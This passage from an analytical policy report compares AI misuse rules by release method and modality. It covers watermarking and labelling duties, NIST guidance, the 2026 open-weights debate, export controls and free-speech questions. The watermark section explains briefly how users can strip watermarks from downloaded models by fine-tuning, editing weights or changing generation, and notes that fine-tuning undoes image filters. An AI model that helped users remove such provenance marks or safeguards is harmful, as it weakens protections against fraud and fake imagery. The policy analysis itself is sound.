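Even a hosted service can leave a gap in this chain, because a provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one, as long as it has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. The exception is reasonable for a film studio that wants unlabeled footage, and the record gives investigators somewhere to start if the user lied.

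These rules apply to services, so a Chinese company that builds a public service on an open model must follow them, but a developer that only publishes weights has no outputs to label. Someone who runs the weights privately must still declare AI-generated content when posting it on a Chinese platform, although the platform may be unable to tell if they don't. Separate, non-binding guidance from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, addresses open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

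### Why provenance marks work better on hosted services

Provenance marks include visible labels, metadata and invisible watermarks. A visible label is easy to understand but can easily be cropped out. Metadata can hold a detailed record of how someone made a file, and a digital signature can show whether anybody has changed that record. But metadata is stored alongside the content, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites remove it when users upload files. An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect, often even after someone has resized or compressed the image.

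Watermarking text is more difficult because there is so little to change. In one common method, each time the model chooses a word, a secret key splits its vocabulary into two halves, and the software makes words from the favoured half slightly more likely. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. If watermarked text used them 70% of the time, a 200-word passage would contain 140, a count that ordinary text would reach less than once in ten million passages. A 20-word message would contain 14, and ordinary text would reach that count about 6% of the time. The method can therefore identify a long article but not a short scam message, and paraphrasing the article would weaken the watermark.

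A hosted service can use all of these marks at low cost. The provider can add the mark once the user can no longer interfere with the generation. It can keep the watermark's key secret and replace a method that attackers have learned to defeat. A regulator can check whether the provider complies by using the service and examining its output.

None of this holds for a model on a user's own computer. The watermark is often added by a separate step in the software that runs the model, and the user can delete that step without changing the weights. Researchers have tried to train the model to produce watermarked content, so that the watermark is built into the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove these watermarks too, by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates content. The user may also have both the original and the altered model, and can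 keep adjusting until a detector no longer finds the watermark.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes standardisation and adoption as the main barriers for watermarks and metadata. That is convincing for hosted services, where the technology works reasonably well and companies mostly need to agree on a format and use it. For open weights, wider adoption would help with the many people who keep the default settings, but it would not stop anyone from removing the mark.

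Models that don't mark their output also make a missing mark weaker evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 400 are real, 300 come from hosted services and 300 come from downloaded models. The hosted services mark 95% of their pictures, and nobody marks the others. The newspaper would find 285 marks, all on fakes, and so catch nearly half of the fakes. But 315 of the 715 unmarked pictures would also be fake, so an editor who treated unmarked pictures as real would be wrong about 44% of them.

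Requiring hosted services to mark their output is therefore worthwhile, mainly as a measure against political fakes and false evidence. It does little for victims of fake nudes or cloned-voice phone calls.

### Release methods and modalities compared

The table shows the main rules and guidance for each combination. The American duty to remove intimate images applies to platforms in every row because it does not depend on how the image was made. The table has no column for photographs or recordings that users send to a model because none of these documents sets separate misuse rules for them.

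| Release method | Text and code | Images and video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service or API | EU testing duties for the largest models; EU and Chinese marking duties; NIST's draft advice on biology and hacking | EU ban on making NCII and CSAM; EU and Chinese marking duties | EU and Chinese marking duties |
| Vetted access | Recommended for frontier models at first by Partnership on AI, and for the yellow zone by Tse and colleagues; the same laws as for a hosted service | The same laws as for a hosted service, but no guidance specific to images | The same laws as for a hosted service, but no guidance specific to voices |
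| Weights published for download | EU testing duties for the largest models and lighter paperwork for others with an open licence; lower danger thresholds from Tse and colleagues | UK offence if the model is designed for CSAM; EU ban, though its effect on general-purpose models is unclear | No specific limit on publishing a voice-cloning model |
| App built on a downloaded model | The app's operator must mark outputs in the EU and China | The operator must mark outputs and comply with the EU ban | The operator must mark outputs in the EU and China |
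| Private use of a downloaded model | Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking | UK offences for making fake intimate images or possessing a CSAM generator; US offence for publishing NCII | Ordinary fraud laws; US limits on automated calls |

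## Should guidance differ by case?

The argument for tailoring guidance to both release method and modality has four steps:

1. The release method determines which safeguards remain once people can use the model.
2. The modality determines what the harm is and how capable a model must be to cause it.
3. A safeguard that works in one case can therefore be useless in another.
4. Guidance that assumes one set of safeguards will therefore be wrong for some models.

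Closing an account can stop a fraudster who uses a hosted chatbot but not one who runs a model on their own computer. Comparing files with known abuse images catches copies, but this method doesn't work for scam calls in a cloned voice because each call is new and has no earlier copy to match.

### What commenters asked NIST for

Several organisations told the U.S. AI Safety Institute that its first draft guidance on misuse, from 2024, did not distinguish enough between models. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, wanted the guidance to account for a model's openness, architecture, training and applications. SIIA (2024) objected in particular to the rule that developers should not widen access to a model until they have adequately managed its misuse risk. It considered this extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for developers of open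 models, who have less control over how people use them.

That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it doesn't make the rule wrong, because a developer can wait if it cannot show that the risk of publishing is acceptable. SIIA also feared that people would expect developers to reduce the risk to zero, although the draft let each organisation set its own tolerance.

The Center for Data Innovation made the most direct request for separate treatment when it called for guidelines tailored to both closed and open-source models in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The think tank also asked AISI to distinguish predictable risks from context-dependent ones and to add a way to report incidents.

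The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society agreed in a joint comment that different harms need different experts, tests and safeguards, since a cyberattack and an abusive image reach their victims by different routes. But they warned against treating each harm in isolation. Fake intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and automated filters for training data often remove too many pictures of LGBTQ+ people. A tool for detecting fake nudes that had the same weakness would fail some of the people most likely to need it.

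CDT considered the second draft a marked improvement. In its comments on that draft, it asked for changes that would apply to every developer rather than separate guidance for open and closed models. It wanted developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists who know how people make and share NCII, and hosting sites to promote good documentation of misuse risk. It also asked that monitoring protect users' privacy, for example by showing staff only anonymous summaries of what people type. The privacy request applies only to models that someone can monitor, so it still depends on the release method.

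### Does the argument hold?

Safeguards depend on more than the release method, because thieves can steal a closed model's weights and some customers can fine-tune it. In the earlier example, a model would contribute to 100 serious incidents a year without safeguards and five behind an API. A 2% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at the start of the year would raise the expected number from five to 6.9. That increase is a good reason to spend money on security, but the API is still far safer than a public download. API fine-tuning leaves the provider's outer safeguards in place, so guidance can treat it as a release method with its own checks.

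The link between modality and harm is looser. Many models now read pictures, write code and speak, so one product may need several sets of safeguards. A developer can handle this by writing a threat profile for each harm and checking each kind of output. One modality can also cover very different harms, which is a harder problem. Phishing emails and browser exploits are both text, but a small model on a laptop can write the emails, while reliable exploits require one of the best models available. Some frauds also combine text, voice and video. Guidance should therefore depend more on the kind of harm than on the modality, though modality is a useful first clue.

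One way to avoid separate rules is to state the result developers must achieve and let them choose the method. NIST's objectives largely do this, which is sensible because safeguards change faster than official documents. The limit on harm can be the same for everyone, but the evidence that a developer has met it must depend on how the model is released. An API provider can count the harmful requests its classifiers caught and the accounts it closed. After a public download the developer sees none of this, so most of the evidence has to come from worst-case testing before release. Instructions may also need to differ, since a small company that publishes an image model may need practical advice on how to meet the limit.

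Having separate categories could also tempt developers to choose the one with the least demanding rules. A company might launch a model through an API to get an easier review, then post the weights a month later. Regulators can limit this by assessing a release based on the widest access the developer plans, and by requiring a new assessment if the plan changes. They can also keep the important duties the same for every category, as the EU's AI Act does with safety tests of the most capable models.

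Guidance should differ only in part. Developers can share a limit on harm and a basic process, but advice on safeguards and evidence should vary with the release method and the kind of harm. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that many regulatory frameworks still do not distinguish open-weight from proprietary models. NIST's second draft handles these differences fairly well, and its main gap is practical advice about images and voices.

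### The dispute over open weights

The political argument in 2026 was mostly about whether governments should restrict open weights at all. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

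Technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Google and OpenAI also signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a ban is the wrong response. In their view, defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can also be breached and misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

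On 27 July Anthropic published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. A government could do this without publishing anything. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thinks open weights may carry a higher risk there because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

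Amodei wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argues that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that an attacker with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

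Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and many other signatories build or host such models. These interests are a reason to check each claim, but they don't show which side is right.

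The two positions are also closer than the publicity suggested. Both reject a ban and see value in testing, though only Amodei asks governments to make testing compulsory. A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a similar view. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement mentions fake intimate images or cloned voices, though the letter's signatories include Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, and the voice company Resemble AI. The debate was about the most capable language models, so it was unlikely to produce much useful advice for either company.

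### Freedom, sovereignty and China

Some supporters of open weights care most about who controls the technology. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data instead of depending on a few providers. Gomes makes a similar case for poorer countries. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips that AI needs, so a downloaded model may be the most practical way for many of the others to get AI they control.

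But free models can create another kind of dependence. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a Chinese professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to also accept Chinese technical standards and rules.

Gomes sees fine-tuning as the real weakness of both open and closed models, and warns that restricting open weights may push users towards channels nobody can audit. Gomes would instead build controls into hardware, for example by using chips that can prove what they are running. This could help with models that need a data centre, but not with image and voice models that run on computers people already own.

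China's government has not settled on a position on open-weight models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as an unresolved tension, not an endorsement of open weights regardless of risk. Chinese companies gain users and trust abroad by publishing weights. Chinese government bodies can also run the models offline, where no foreign provider can cut them off.

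Cheung and Wang report that China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting the most advanced models. They also describe a scholar's three-tier proposal, under which developers of basic models would file information with regulators, frontier models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay unpublished. Neither the restrictions nor the proposal has become law.

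Webster suggests that officials may feel able to wait, because Chinese models are about six months behind American ones and any serious danger should appear in the United States first. Waiting would be risky because any dangerous Chinese model already public when the warning came would stay in circulation.

### What a ban or export control could reach

The US government could ban American developers from publishing new weights and make American hosting sites and cloud companies remove foreign ones. But it could not delete copies from home computers or make foreign websites take weights down.

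US officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. This would have effectively barred American companies from using those developers' models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The government had not listed them by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

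Amodei points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not affect them. Suppose 10,000 Americans use a Chinese open model, ten of them for crime. If 90% of the lawful users obey a ban and none of the criminals do, the ban stops 8,991 lawful users and no criminals. If hosting sites also removed the files, and this deterred half the criminals, five would stop. Stopping five criminals could justify these restrictions for a model that might help start a pandemic, but hardly for one that writes fraudulent emails.

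Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that a US ban would leave the open-weight market to Chinese models. Hedlin proposes instead that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for safety and performance. Hedlin also thinks open weights will probably need different safety rules. The plan depends on built-in safeguards that still work after release, but researchers have not yet built any that withstand a determined attacker.

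Export controls fit closed models better than open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's hosted models, although it had previously held that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the user also received technology or source code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The order applied to models that Anthropic could still monitor and withdraw.

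Just Security points out that a developer applying export controls to a public download would need to check who each user was, which would end open access. It adds that such controls do little about misuse at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Amodei favors controlling advanced chips, because a company needs a great many of them to train a leading model. Chip controls would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning an image generator on photographs of a classmate, since that doesn't take many chips.

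### Are model weights speech?

A US ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially wary of rules that make people ask permission before they publish.

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that AI outputs are protected because people have a right to receive information and companies make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. This protection does not necessarily extend to a model's weights, which resemble a machine part because they are numbers a computer uses to perform tasks. But publishing weights also communicates something, since researchers can study them and discuss what they find.

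In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. US courts have required licensing systems in other fields to provide quick decisions and appeals to a judge. Either protection would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access without warning.

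Laws against particular uses are easier to defend in court. The government can prosecute someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice without deciding whether the voice model is speech.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Three questions about open models are factual: whether they help defenders more than attackers, how many people could run a very large one without safeguards, and whether a US ban would move users to Chinese models. The answer to the first may differ between hacking, where companies can patch software, and biology. Worst-case tests, experiments with novices and better records of attacks would help answer the questions about misuse, but nobody can test the effect of a ban in advance.

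Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, two people could accept that publishing a certain model would free a million small organisations from dependence on foreign providers and add a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, but still disagree about whether to publish it.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The industry letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for danger before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is often reasonable for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it. Waiting is much harder to defend for released weights, which nobody can recall, at least when the first incident could be very large.

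### Four cases

| Case | Who is best placed to reduce harm | Measure most likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that is strong at hacking | The provider | Classifiers and account monitoring, with vetted access for defenders |
| The same model as open weights | The developer, before publication | Worst-case testing, then a delay while others repair software |
| A small open image model | Hosting sites and app stores | Removing nudify apps and models of real people |
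| An open voice-cloning model | Banks | A pause and a call to a known number before a large payment |

The provider of the hosted hacking model sees every request and can change the safeguards for all users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Providers should also watch for unusual use of established accounts, since keys can be stolen, and approve security teams before an emergency, since safeguards can refuse legitimate requests by mistake. Withdrawing the model would take a useful tool from those teams, so it makes sense only if the other controls fail badly.

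For the same model released as open weights, the developer's most important decision comes before publication. The developer should test the worst case by fine-tuning the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the weights private if the fine-tuned model can reliably break into real systems.

A delay helps only if others use it to repair their software. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, 71% would still be open after two weeks, the delay Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, and 6% after four months. In practice, the last flaws would take longest to fix. Once the weights are public, software companies and network defenders have to do most of the defensive work.

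For the **small open image model**, fine-tuning can undo the developer's filtering, so the companies that distribute apps and altered models matter more than the developer. Most teenagers who make fake nudes rely on an app or a ready-made model, and hosting sites, app stores and payment companies can make both much harder to find. These companies need to act together, or users will move the files elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. Social networks can remove the pictures that still get through. None of this will stop offenders who trade CSAM models privately, so that problem is left mainly to the police.

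The developer of an open voice-cloning model can limit the download to preset voices, as Microsoft did with the real-time version of VibeVoice. But a scammer can still use an older copy or a hosted service with weak safeguards, so one developer's limits give people little protection.

A bank can intervene no matter which model the scammer used. Calling the customer back on a known number can expose an impersonator. If the scammer has deceived the customer, a pause before a large transfer gives the customer time to call the relative or manager who supposedly needs the money. The pause won't help if the customer pays in cash or insists on going ahead. NIST's draft is not written for banks, which would need guidance from their own regulators.
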